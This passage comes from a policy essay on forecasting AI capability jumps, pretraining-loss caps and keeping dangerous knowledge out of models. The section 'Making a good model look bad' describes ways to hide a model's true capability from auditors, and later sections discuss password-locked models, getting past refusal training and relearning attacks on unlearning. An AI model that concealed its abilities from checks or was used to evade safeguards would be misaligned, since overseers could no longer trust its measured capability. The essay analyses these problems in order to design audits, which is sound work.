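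They made their predictions with partly trained versions of the open 3-billion-parameter model OpenLLaMA and checked them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models in the same family. On all four tests, the predicted loss met their standard for success, which was to be within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the stronger 3-billion-parameter versions to find out how early the method would have worked.

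| Test | How far ahead the prediction worked, in pretraining compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 4.3× |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 3.9× |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9× |

If a developer uses four times as much pretraining compute for each new generation, the method gives at best one generation of warning. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted some abilities about 1,000 times ahead in compute, but only on tasks where smaller models already did better than chance. The tolerance of 0.1 is also wide, given that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 0.08 apart in OpenAI's series. That comparison is rough because the series uses different data.

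Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned Meta's stronger LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast remains untested because it assumes a larger model trained on the same data, which they did not have. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, and agents have produced the more worrying recent jumps.

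Other researchers predict scores directly from computing power, without looking for a threshold. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests when the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 results to estimate the high end of what models reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and current post-training. That is close to an estimate of the ability attainable with the field's present methods, so a new method such as reasoning training could raise the whole curve.

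Snell and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models showed the ability sooner, but their scores still turned sharply upward. Narrowing the gap through better elicitation would therefore have moved these early jumps to earlier models and given people some warning, without making the jumps much more gradual.

### Reasoning models

The gap between what models show and what they can do narrowed most clearly with the move to reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same pretraining loss. If Epoch AI is right that reasoning training took little additional compute, any leading company could already have made the same gain in 2024.

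The effect is also visible across the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on its index grew about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. METR's time horizon for software tasks began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The early index scores are less reliable, because Epoch AI had to extend the series back to December 2021 and advises caution with scores from before 2023. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data from September 2026, starts in 2023 and finds growth of 6 points a year for the best models without reasoning and 14 for the best models with it.

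In that analysis, the trend line for reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the line for other models in September 2024, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, the best models were 29 points above where the old line had been in September 2024. The old rate would have produced 11 of those points, the initial step accounts for about 5, and the steeper slope accounts for the other 13 or 14. Most of the gain beyond the old trend therefore came from improvements over those 21 months rather than from the initial step.

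The April date is puzzling because reasoning models arrived five months later. The way analysts fit such trends may explain the gap. If they fit a line that can change slope but can't jump, it has to bend early to pass through a later step. Epoch AI's two lines for 2023 to 2026 cross in early February 2024 when extended backward, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview. The dates alone therefore can't settle whether the April bend reflects a cause in September or something else that began in the spring.

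Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the link more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and judging each curve by how well it predicted later results held back from the fitting. For three measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), a separate straight line for reasoning models did best, with a step up and a slope two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not firmly establish a clean break.

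The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It used WeirdML, a test in which a model has five attempts to write working machine-learning code without outside tools. If better pretraining had caused the general speed-up, progress on WeirdML should probably have sped up too. Reinforcement learning explains the difference more easily, because companies have concentrated it on mathematics and on programming with tools, where a program can check the answer. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

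Even a firm link to reasoning models would not identify the exact cause, because developers began using more inference compute, did more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning over the same few months. All three are ways of getting more from a base model, which supports the closing-gap explanation. Later years are harder to interpret because Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, and companies also improved their base models during that time. The slope of 14 points a year therefore combines a narrowing gap with rising attainable ability, in unknown proportions.

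### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In the accompanying technical report, called a system card, Anthropic (2026) described "a striking leap" in scores over Claude Opus 4.6, which it had released two months earlier. Before Mythos Preview, the scores of Anthropic's models on its internal capability index had risen in a nearly straight line.

Anthropic's estimates of how much steeper the line had become depend on where the change begins. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, gives two of them.

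| Model at which the slope changes | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the later starting point, one unusually strong model determines almost the entire slope, and moving its announcement date by a few weeks would change the result considerably. The distance from the old line is a steadier measure. A reader of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quoted Anthropic's figures for it. The eight models up to Opus 4.6 gave a slope of about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1 point above the line, within the margin of error.

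That contrast suggests the gain was specific to one model rather than shared by everything Anthropic was building. A larger or better base model would explain it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research speculated that improved pretraining was a substantial cause, and according to leaked information, Mythos Preview was in a new tier above the Opus models. Anthropic attributes the gain to advances by human researchers, which it confirmed by interviewing them. It gave details to external reviewers but not to the public, so the public can't tell whether those advances concerned pretraining, reinforcement learning or something else.

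Epoch AI's public index shows less of a break. Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below the trend for the best models from all companies, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was half a point above it. The industry stayed roughly on trend, so part of the apparent jump may be Anthropic catching up and then moving slightly ahead. Epoch AI lists no score for Mythos Preview itself. Naam used a Claude model to help convert Anthropic's score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, but at least one of his other converted scores does not match the published figure.

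The strongest outside evidence for a jump comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks models' 80% time horizon on cybersecurity tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was removed. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

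AISI can't say by how much, because its test had no tasks hard enough to show where Mythos Preview would begin to fail. The model completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and the longest takes an expert only 12 hours. AISI also doesn't know whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. On METR's software tasks, adding Mythos Preview shortened the estimated doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4, though those tasks also become unreliable at that level.

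The cybersecurity results could be real without Mythos Preview being unusually intelligent. *What I learned this week*, from Dwarkesh Patel's newsletter, argues that earlier models could find individual software flaws, while Mythos Preview could keep working long enough to combine five of them into one attack. A small gain in reliability on each part of an attack could produce a large gain in completed attacks.

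The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, fits this explanation fairly well. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. If all the steps were equally hard, those averages would correspond to success rates of about 98% and 95% per step. The newer model would then be making about half as many mistakes, a solid improvement but a much smaller change than going from no complete attacks to several. With so few attempts, all three successes would also have gone to Mythos Preview about one time in ten even if the two models had been equally good.

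Chained attacks explain less of the break in the trend, because earlier models also had to combine steps to complete AISI's longer tasks, so the trend already includes that effect. If a model makes mistakes at a steady rate, halving the rate doubles the length of task it can complete 80% of the time. To beat the trend, a model has to reduce its mistakes faster than its predecessors did. The sceptical argument explains the public impression of a new ability well, but it doesn't explain a result above AISI's trend or 5.8 points above Anthropic's.

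GPT-5.5 performed similarly, which also counts against an explanation specific to Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards such skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently.

Part of the cybersecurity gain appeared after the announcement. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI doesn't explain what Anthropic changed. A company would not normally pretrain a model again for such an update, so the extra gain probably came from further post-training.

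In April, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concluded that the jump was probably an exception. The figures Kaplan published in December make that less likely. Anthropic's index rose 9.5 points in less than six months, from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2, the company's strongest model on sale by early December. That is at least 19 points a year, compared with 13.6 before Mythos Preview, and the index rose even faster for unreleased models. The jump now looks more like an early sign of faster progress at Anthropic, whatever the cause.

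### What would have made each jump smaller

The table compares an alternative in which developers had already brought out most of what their existing models could do with one in which they had agreed not to go below the pretraining loss of the best model available just before the jump. The table also includes the mathematical results that OpenAI reported at a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

| Jump | Smaller with a smaller gap? | Smaller with a pretraining cap? | Confidence |
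|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent abilities in early base models | Hardly, but visible earlier | Yes | High |
| Reasoning models, from September 2024 | Yes | Hardly | High for the cap, moderate for the gap |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Perhaps slightly | Probably | Low to moderate |
| OpenAI's mathematical results | Perhaps partly | Probably | Low |

A smaller gap would clearly have reduced one of the four jumps and might have reduced two others. A cap on latent capability would almost certainly have reduced one jump and probably two more. It would hardly have affected the remaining jump, which has the best evidence of a closing gap.

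The explanation is most certain for the early base models. Most of them had little or no post-training, so their size and training data account for nearly all the difference, although the scoring made the change look more sudden than it was. For reasoning models, the nearly constant loss is good evidence that a cap on latent capability would not have helped at first, though it might have slowed later improvements from better base models. It is less certain that a smaller gap would have helped, because somebody would have had to invent the training method sooner. OpenAI had encouraging results by mid-2023, more than a year before o1-preview, so earlier disclosure could at least have reduced the surprise for everyone else.

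The other two attributions depend on information the companies haven't disclosed. If Anthropic's unpublished advance was mainly a better reinforcement learning method, Mythos Preview should be listed under the gap instead of the cap. No one has published a test that separates the new base model's effect on OpenAI's mathematical results from the effects of later training and inference compute.

Four cases are also too few to show how often each kind of jump occurs. People remember these because they were surprising and a company announced them. A gap that closed inside a laboratory, or a dangerous skill that no benchmark covered, would not appear on the list.

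## Whether a general limit can be measured and kept, and what builds up under it

A pretraining cap can soften a jump only if developers can measure how capable their base models are and then keep to the limit. Loss is an awkward measure because it depends on the test text, the training data and the tokenizer as well as on how good the model is. Research also continues while a cap is in place, so lifting the cap could cause the kind of jump it was meant to prevent.

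### Putting two losses on one scale

Developers usually report loss per token, but tokenizers cut text into pieces of different lengths. A longer token contains more text, so it is harder to predict. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference. (A byte is the computer's unit of storage, and an ordinary English letter takes up one.) The formula is

bits per byte = loss per token in nats / (ln 2 × average bytes per token).

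A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits.

Suppose one laboratory reports a loss of 0.90 per token, with tokens averaging 4.0 bytes, and another reports 0.95, with tokens averaging 4.4 bytes. The first model uses 0.90/(0.693 × 4.0), or 0.325 bits per byte. The second uses 0.95/(0.693 × 4.4), or 0.311, so it compresses better despite its higher published loss. If developers had agreed not to go below 0.92 per token, the limit would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

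Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested using bits per byte for future comparisons between companies, in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data "a special case".

Converting the units doesn't make losses comparable if the companies test on different text. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 would be about 0.27 bits per byte if OpenAI's tokens averaged 4 bytes. Anthropic reports 0.225 to 0.250 for its 2026 models, but it uses its own data and its own units, so we can't infer anything from how close the figures are.

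Even a shared test set can favor one company. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers commonly report perplexity on a single body of text, although any such text mixes several kinds of language. Its benchmark measures how well a model predicts each of 546 kinds of English and code. In the invented example below, measured in bits per byte, model X is better at code and model Y is better at prose.

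| | Code | Prose | Test with 80% code | Test with 20% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Model Y | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

A limit of 0.29 on the first test would stop X and allow Y, while a limit of 0.50 on the second would stop Y and allow X. Each company would therefore have a reason to argue for testing on text that its own models predict badly.

Larsen and colleagues don't consider this a serious obstacle, and think a reasonable third party could make a shared dataset fairly easily. Collecting the text does seem manageable, but the third party would also have to keep it secret. Under a cap, a company that knew the text could gain by training its model to predict it badly, whereas testers normally worry that a company will train on the test to get too good a score.

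Comparison between companies may not be necessary at first. Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter that the change in loss within one company's family of models matters most early on. Each company could promise, for example, not to train a base model that predicts a fixed text better than its best model of November 2026 does. Such promises need no common unit, but they would forbid other companies from catching up with the leader, whereas a common limit would restrict the leader first. Companies that are behind would therefore have little reason to sign.

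### How far to trust OpenAI's curve

Measurements within one company can also mislead. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published series, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's change of tokenizer with GPT-4o could have exaggerated that ratio. Suppose the newer tokens contain 5% more of the test text and the chart doesn't correct for it. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 on the older scale, so the chart would understate the improvement by about 0.04. The chart shows a fall of only about 0.09 over four years at the earlier rate, so adding the missing 0.04 would bring the acceleration closer to five times than seven. The tokenizer can't have caused the bend itself,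 because OpenAI changed it almost two years earlier.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. A small sample gives a noisier average, but every model is tested on the same text, so much of the noise cancels out in comparisons between models. A more serious risk is that the sample is too narrow. If OpenAI added a lot of programming data to its training in 2026, its models' loss on OpenAI's own code could have fallen much faster than the models improved in general. The curve's shape would then be partly a measurement artifact, as Toby Ord suspects it may be.

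Anthropic's losses offer a partial check, since the company measures them on different text. 机器之心 reports losses of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for the internal model of November 2026. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year over the first 37 months and about 0.043 a year over the next seven. The rate of decline roughly doubled, which can fairly be compared with OpenAI's sevenfold increase because the ratio between two rates doesn't depend on the units.

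This is a rough estimate from three points, one of them an unreleased model. It suggests the speed-up in pretraining is real, because it also appears at a second company, on other data. But the second company's speed-up was a doubling, much smaller than OpenAI's sevenfold increase. OpenAI may have been making up for several slow years, or its test text may exaggerate its recent progress.

OpenAI could narrow this down by running the same 13 models on several fixed texts, such as novels, mathematics and other companies' code, and reporting bits per byte for each. Pachocki suggests in OpenAI's essay that general text would be useful for comparing GPT-2 and GPT-3 with modern models.

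There may be little time to resolve the measurement problem. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, the next models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. By early 2027, that would put OpenAI in the range where Pachocki expects important new abilities. If the curve exaggerates OpenAI's progress, the models that reach those losses will also be a smaller advance than they appear.

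### Making a good model look bad

Kaplan's methods for raising a reported loss, such as changing the end of the training schedule, are fairly subtle. Larsen and colleagues describe a cruder one, in which a company builds an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every token containing a Z. Since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, so the model could meet any cap based on loss.

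That would fool nobody, but a milder version could be enough to meet the limit. Suppose a base model has a true loss of 0.70 and the limit requires a loss of at least 0.75. If the company trains the model to give one token in every thousand such a low probability that the token's loss rises by 50 nats, the average loss rises by 50/1,000, or 0.05. The model now just meets the limit, with 99.9% of its predictions unchanged.

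An auditor would miss this trick if they saw only the average loss, but would spot it immediately from the loss on each token. A company could instead make the model slightly less confident about everything, which raises the loss without changing how it ranks possible tokens. Auditors can correct for this by sharpening the probabilities to minimize the loss on a separate sample before running the real test.

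Larsen and colleagues also propose a more general check, in which auditors briefly train the model to bring out ability that the company has hidden. If a little ordinary next-token training reduces the loss a lot, the company's original figure was misleading. The experiments with password-locked models give some reason to think this could work, because a few good examples often recovered most of a hidden ability. But training on some data might worsen the loss in a way that is hard to undo.

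To catch most of these methods, an outside auditor would need:

- the training code, the training data and the schedule, to look for choices that raise the loss without making the finished model weaker;
- the probability the model gives to each token of a text that the company has never seen;
- the weights, with enough computing power for the extra training;
- records of every large training run, including runs for models that the company never plans to release.

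Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could do this work if their access includes base models and training data. Larsen and colleagues support the limit only if a reasonable third party judges whether companies keep to it.

Confidential reports to an auditor would also avoid two problems with publication. OpenAI accepts that publishing its losses shows competitors where it stands. Anthropic also had legal reasons for caution, since it had just sold shares to the public. Mowshowitz pointed out that investors might ask why the figures were missing from its prospectus, and he expected the company to wait until its quiet period ended on 14 December. Anthropic published anyway, ten days before that date.

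Honest changes in training may cause more trouble than cheating. A developer might have good technical reasons to adopt multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts several tokens at once, or masked prediction, in which it fills in gaps using the text on both sides. Either would make the ordinary loss a less reliable measure of the model's strength. Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming in such cases. They expect people to notice the worst abuses and amend the standard over time. That seems reasonable for a few large companies with auditors inside them, if the amendments keep up with the training methods.

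### Counting computing power instead

A limit on training compute avoids the problem of choosing a test text. An auditor can estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a training run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already use this measure to impose safety duties on developers of frontier models, which they define by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

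That threshold now looks too high to cover many of the models it was written for. According to IT之家, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that some of these models advanced the frontier. If governments had made 10²⁶ a hard cap at the start of the year, Anthropic could still have released most of its models.

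Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he thinks now contribute more to progress than larger training runs. He believes a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run. Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. The company's figures come from its own staff, but in one respect they work against its interests, because they strengthen the case for regulating its models more tightly.

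A fixed compute limit therefore loosens every year. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a training run at the limit t years from now will be equivalent to one using g^t times as much compute today. After two years, that is 9 times as much with a threefold yearly gain and 100 times as much with a tenfold gain. To keep the limit equally strict, regulators would have to divide it by g every year, but they can only estimate g afterward. A loss limit doesn't have this problem, because a better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss directly.

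Compute has one advantage as a guide to what a base model could become. For *Prescriptive Scaling*, Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that only 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining compute, then checked the curve against models that came out later.

On four of six tests, the share of newer models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. The attainable score also rose consistently with compute, whereas base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less. The researchers conclude that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than its raw score does. An evaluator who tests only base models could therefore rank two models wrongly. The evaluator would underestimate potential most on reasoning and instruction-following, where base models scored well below the curve. Base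 models were already close to the curve on knowledge tests.

Part of this regularity comes from the method, because the top of a large group of scores is bound to look smoother than the scores of individual models. Knowing the compute helped only moderately. The S-shaped curve had an average calibration error of 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a flat line that ignored compute. The study's main example is a budget of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the legal threshold.

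Mathematics was the exception among the tests, and it is the most relevant to a cap. Newer models kept exceeding the curve that Zhang and colleagues had fitted to older ones, so models could do more with the same amount of compute. Kaplan describes the same thing at Anthropic. A compute limit may work fairly well for a model's knowledge, but it is weaker for the reasoning that AI research depends on.

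Auditors could use compute records to find out which models exist, because a training run that needs thousands of chips for weeks is hard to hide. They could then use loss to measure how good those models are. A company that could match frontier models with a small fraction of the usual compute would escape the compute check, and this risk grows as algorithms improve.

### What accumulates while a cap holds

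Jeffrey Heninger explains the basic worry in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. Suppose governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so developers could immediately train models with far more computing power than before. AI might then advance extremely quickly for a while, or even jump all at once. Safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of models, and the public would have less time to get used to them. Heninger writes that if people knew this would happen, it might be better not to pause.

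Under a cap on pretraining loss, companies could keep accumulating chips, collecting data, buying examples from experts and testing new algorithms on small models. They would also keep improving their scaffolds and post-training on the models they were still allowed to have, and could apply those improvements to a stronger base model as soon as the rules permitted one. Because developers could use some of this progress during the cap, Larsen and colleagues expect a cap on pretraining loss to build up a little less overhang than a cap on general capabilities would.

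Anthropic is running a small version of this experiment. It has postponed pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei acknowledges that this will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all.

The size of the jump depends on how much research continues under the cap and how people lift it. Suppose attainable ability would normally rise by 1 point a month, and a cap holds it at 100 for a year. Research continues at half speed because nobody can try new ideas in a full-sized run, so half a point of unused progress builds up each month. Developers might use all of it at month 12, or they might go up by 3 points at each of months 12, 15 and 18. This example leaves out post-training.

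| | No cap | Cap lifted at once | Cap lifted in three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before month 12 | 112 | 100 | 100 |
| Just after month 12 | 112 | 106 | 103 |
| Month 15 | 115 | 109 | 106 |
| Month 18 | 118 | 112 | 109 |
| Month 24 | 124 | 118 | 115 |
| Largest sudden rise | None | 6 | 3 |

Lifting the cap at once produces half a year's normal progress in a single step. Ability still stays 6 points below where it would be without a cap, so the cap permanently delays progress by six months. Lifting it in steps halves the largest jump and adds three months to the delay. The last step uses up the reserve, and progress then continues at the normal rate.

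The result is much worse if the cap doesn't slow research at all. The reserve is then 12 points at the end of the year, and lifting the cap all at once puts ability straight back on its old path. Steps of 3 points every three months would only match researchers' new discoveries over the same period, so 9 points would remain in reserve however long the schedule ran. A staged release can clear the reserve only if each step exceeds the progress made since the last one.

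OpenAI's figures show how large a real reserve might be. Suppose developers had capped loss at 0.732 for a year while research continued at half the recent rate. They would have built up about 0.078 of unused improvement, and the first model after the cap could have a loss of about 0.65. That would skip Pachocki's entire range from 0.70 to 0.68. If they instead lowered the loss in steps of 0.02, they could pause to examine at least one model within that range.

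A larger reserve of unused progress also puts more strain on the agreement, because a company gains more by breaking the limit before its rivals do. Larsen and colleagues add that someone could leak or steal the new algorithms, which would help developers who had never agreed to the cap. Algorithms are harder to track than new chips because they can be sent by email.

### Precedents, and what the delay is worth

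Heninger looked for overhang in other technologies that depend on one very important input, as vehicles depend on engines, and found none. The closest case he found was the land speed record, which showed some catch-up growth, but the growth was brief and few people had put much effort into the technology.

Readers proposed a better example in the LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*. After the First World War, the great powers agreed at the Washington Naval Conference to limit their battleships. The treaty system ended in 1936, and by one dataset the tonnage of the US Navy rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. One commenter stressed that aircraft had kept improving while ships were limited, so the navy that emerged relied on carriers, which had become far more powerful.

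Heninger looked into the case and was not persuaded. Some of the tonnage figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. Even taken at face value, they showed a surge for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He thought the size of a navy depended mostly on the international situation, and another commenter agreed that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. That explanation is more convincing than a delayed release of shipbuilding technology.

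The naval treaties may be a better guide to how countries get around a limit. The United States improved its ships within the permitted weight, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported its ships' weight, and Japan left the treaty. An AI company could respond to a loss cap in any of these ways. Doing more reinforcement learning on a permitted base model would be like the American approach.

The survey is only modest evidence that lifting an AI cap would not cause a sudden jump in capabilities. Countries have rarely paused an important technology, so there are few cases in which an overhang could have appeared. A reader of AI Impacts also suggested that AI might differ from most technologies, which advance through research that a pause stops. AI progress may depend more on computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

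Kaplan's account of recent progress weakens that objection, because he thinks algorithms now matter more than the size of a training run. But a pretraining cap would not stop research on algorithms, which Heninger's historical cases suggest is the usual bottleneck. Companies still need computing power for that research, to run experiments, generate synthetic data and do reinforcement learning, and a cap could free up chips for these uses.

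Larsen and colleagues accept that a cap is likely to create some overhang but still think the delay is worthwhile. They support the proposal even in its current form, partly because the limits might last or be lifted gradually. They also point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some kind of reserve. Companies that move chips from capability research to safety can move them back, and companies that delay a release already have the finished model.

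How people use the time matters more than whether a reserve exists. During its six-week delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other staff. UA.News also reports that the company has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. Better security reduces one danger of an overhang by making unused algorithms harder to steal. It is less clear how much alignment research can achieve in six weeks. Amodei says he will extend the delay if security work has not progressed enough by January.

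A harder problem is that dangerous progress might happen while the cap is still in place. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even more capable systems despite the limit on perplexity. In that case, even a perfectly enforced cap might not prevent the feedback loop that Pachocki fears.

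They would therefore prefer to limit research on pretraining algorithms as well as large training runs. Limiting the research would shrink the reserve at its source, and in the worked example it would bring the 6-point jump closer to zero. But it would be much harder to enforce. An auditor can find a training run that occupies a data center for weeks, while a new algorithm may begin as a few lines of code in a small experiment. The same experiment might also serve safety research.

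## Whether particular dangerous abilities can be kept out of a model

A general cap limits everything a model can do, including medicine and bookkeeping. Developers could instead leave general ability alone and keep one dangerous field out of the model, such as knowledge useful for making biological weapons. They can train the model to refuse requests in that field, try to erase the knowledge after training, or never include it in the training data. Of the three, leaving the knowledge out of the training data has the best evidence of lowering the ability a model can reach, rather than just hiding it.

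### Suppressing, removing and never teaching

Refusal training suppresses an ability by fine-tuning the model to decline certain requests, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that the underlying capability stays intact. Unlearning is meant to remove the ability. The developer adjusts a finished model until it does badly on the chosen material, while trying to preserve its performance on everything else. Data filtering deletes the material from the pretraining text, so the model never learns it.

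The difference appears in the elicitation gap, G = A − S. The scores below are invented, but they follow the pattern of the experiments in this section. They represent results on a four-option test of the dangerous field, where guessing scores 25. The small budget covers a short round of fine-tuning, and the large one is enough to teach the whole field again.

| | Shown ability | Attainable, small budget | Attainable, large budget | Gap at the small budget |
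|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60 | 62 | 65 | 2 |
| Refusal training | 5 | 62 | 65 | 57 |
| Unlearning | 28 | 57 | 65 | 29 |
| Filtered data | 27 | 30 | 62 | 3 |

Refusal training produces the lowest shown ability and the widest gap between what a model shows and what it can do. If someone gets past the refusals, the score can jump by 57 points although the model has learned nothing. That may be acceptable for a model on the developer's own servers, where the company can watch for misuse and repair the safeguard, but not for one with public weights. Filtering the training data lowers the ability the model can reach, so little hidden ability remains unless someone trains the model enough to teach it the field again. Unlearning would have the same effect if it worked as intended.

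### How much unlearned knowledge comes back

It is hard to tell whether unlearning has erased a fact or hidden it, because retraining the model on that fact may teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. They split the facts into five groups, applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning had erased the facts, retraining on the four groups would not have helped the model with the fifth.

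Researchers tried three unlearning methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, so unlearning had left most of the knowledge in the weights. The 88% includes lucky guesses, which make the recovery look more complete than it was. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovered to 53%, the ratio would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 80%.

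The result differed for made-up birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, recovery stayed below 35%, while a model that had never seen the birthdays could get 31% right. Recently taught facts may therefore be easier to erase than facts from pretraining, and testing an unlearning method on them can make it look better than it is. The experiment covered only facts, and Deeb and Roger note that a skill such as programming would be hard to divide into independent parts.

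Their warning applies to some of the newest work, which tests on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors that researchers first teach to the model. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed relearning more than older methods did, but not as much as retraining the model without the data. *BLADE* (2026) reports excellent forgetting at first, which weakens when the model trains on the forgotten material. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that the knowledge eventually returns with every method, and that what matters is how fast. Any model can learn facts it is trained on, so relearning doesn't prove that the facts had survived in the weights. A fairer test is to compare the model with one that never saw them.

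*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) says that current unlearning methods still lack robustness and that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo their effects. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), cites a 2024 study which concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, much as safety fine-tuning does.

Researchers usually measure relearning with a small, fixed amount of training. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) does this to rank methods and acknowledges that more training would recover more ability from every model. Such a test measures how much ability a model can regain with that little training. The top-ranked method may only have increased the training needed for recovery from a trivial amount to a small one.

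### Leaving the material out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some with text on biology that could be misused and some without it.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for a list of technical terms, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. Over 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest went to a small classifier, which judged from context whether each was about the unwanted subject. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining set.

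O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original test just by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a second version that scored each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

They found no loss of general ability outside biology, but they tested this with broad measures of knowledge, common sense and reading, which might not detect a loss in a specialized field. The filter also discards a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of the unwanted documents, only 44% of what it flags is unwanted.

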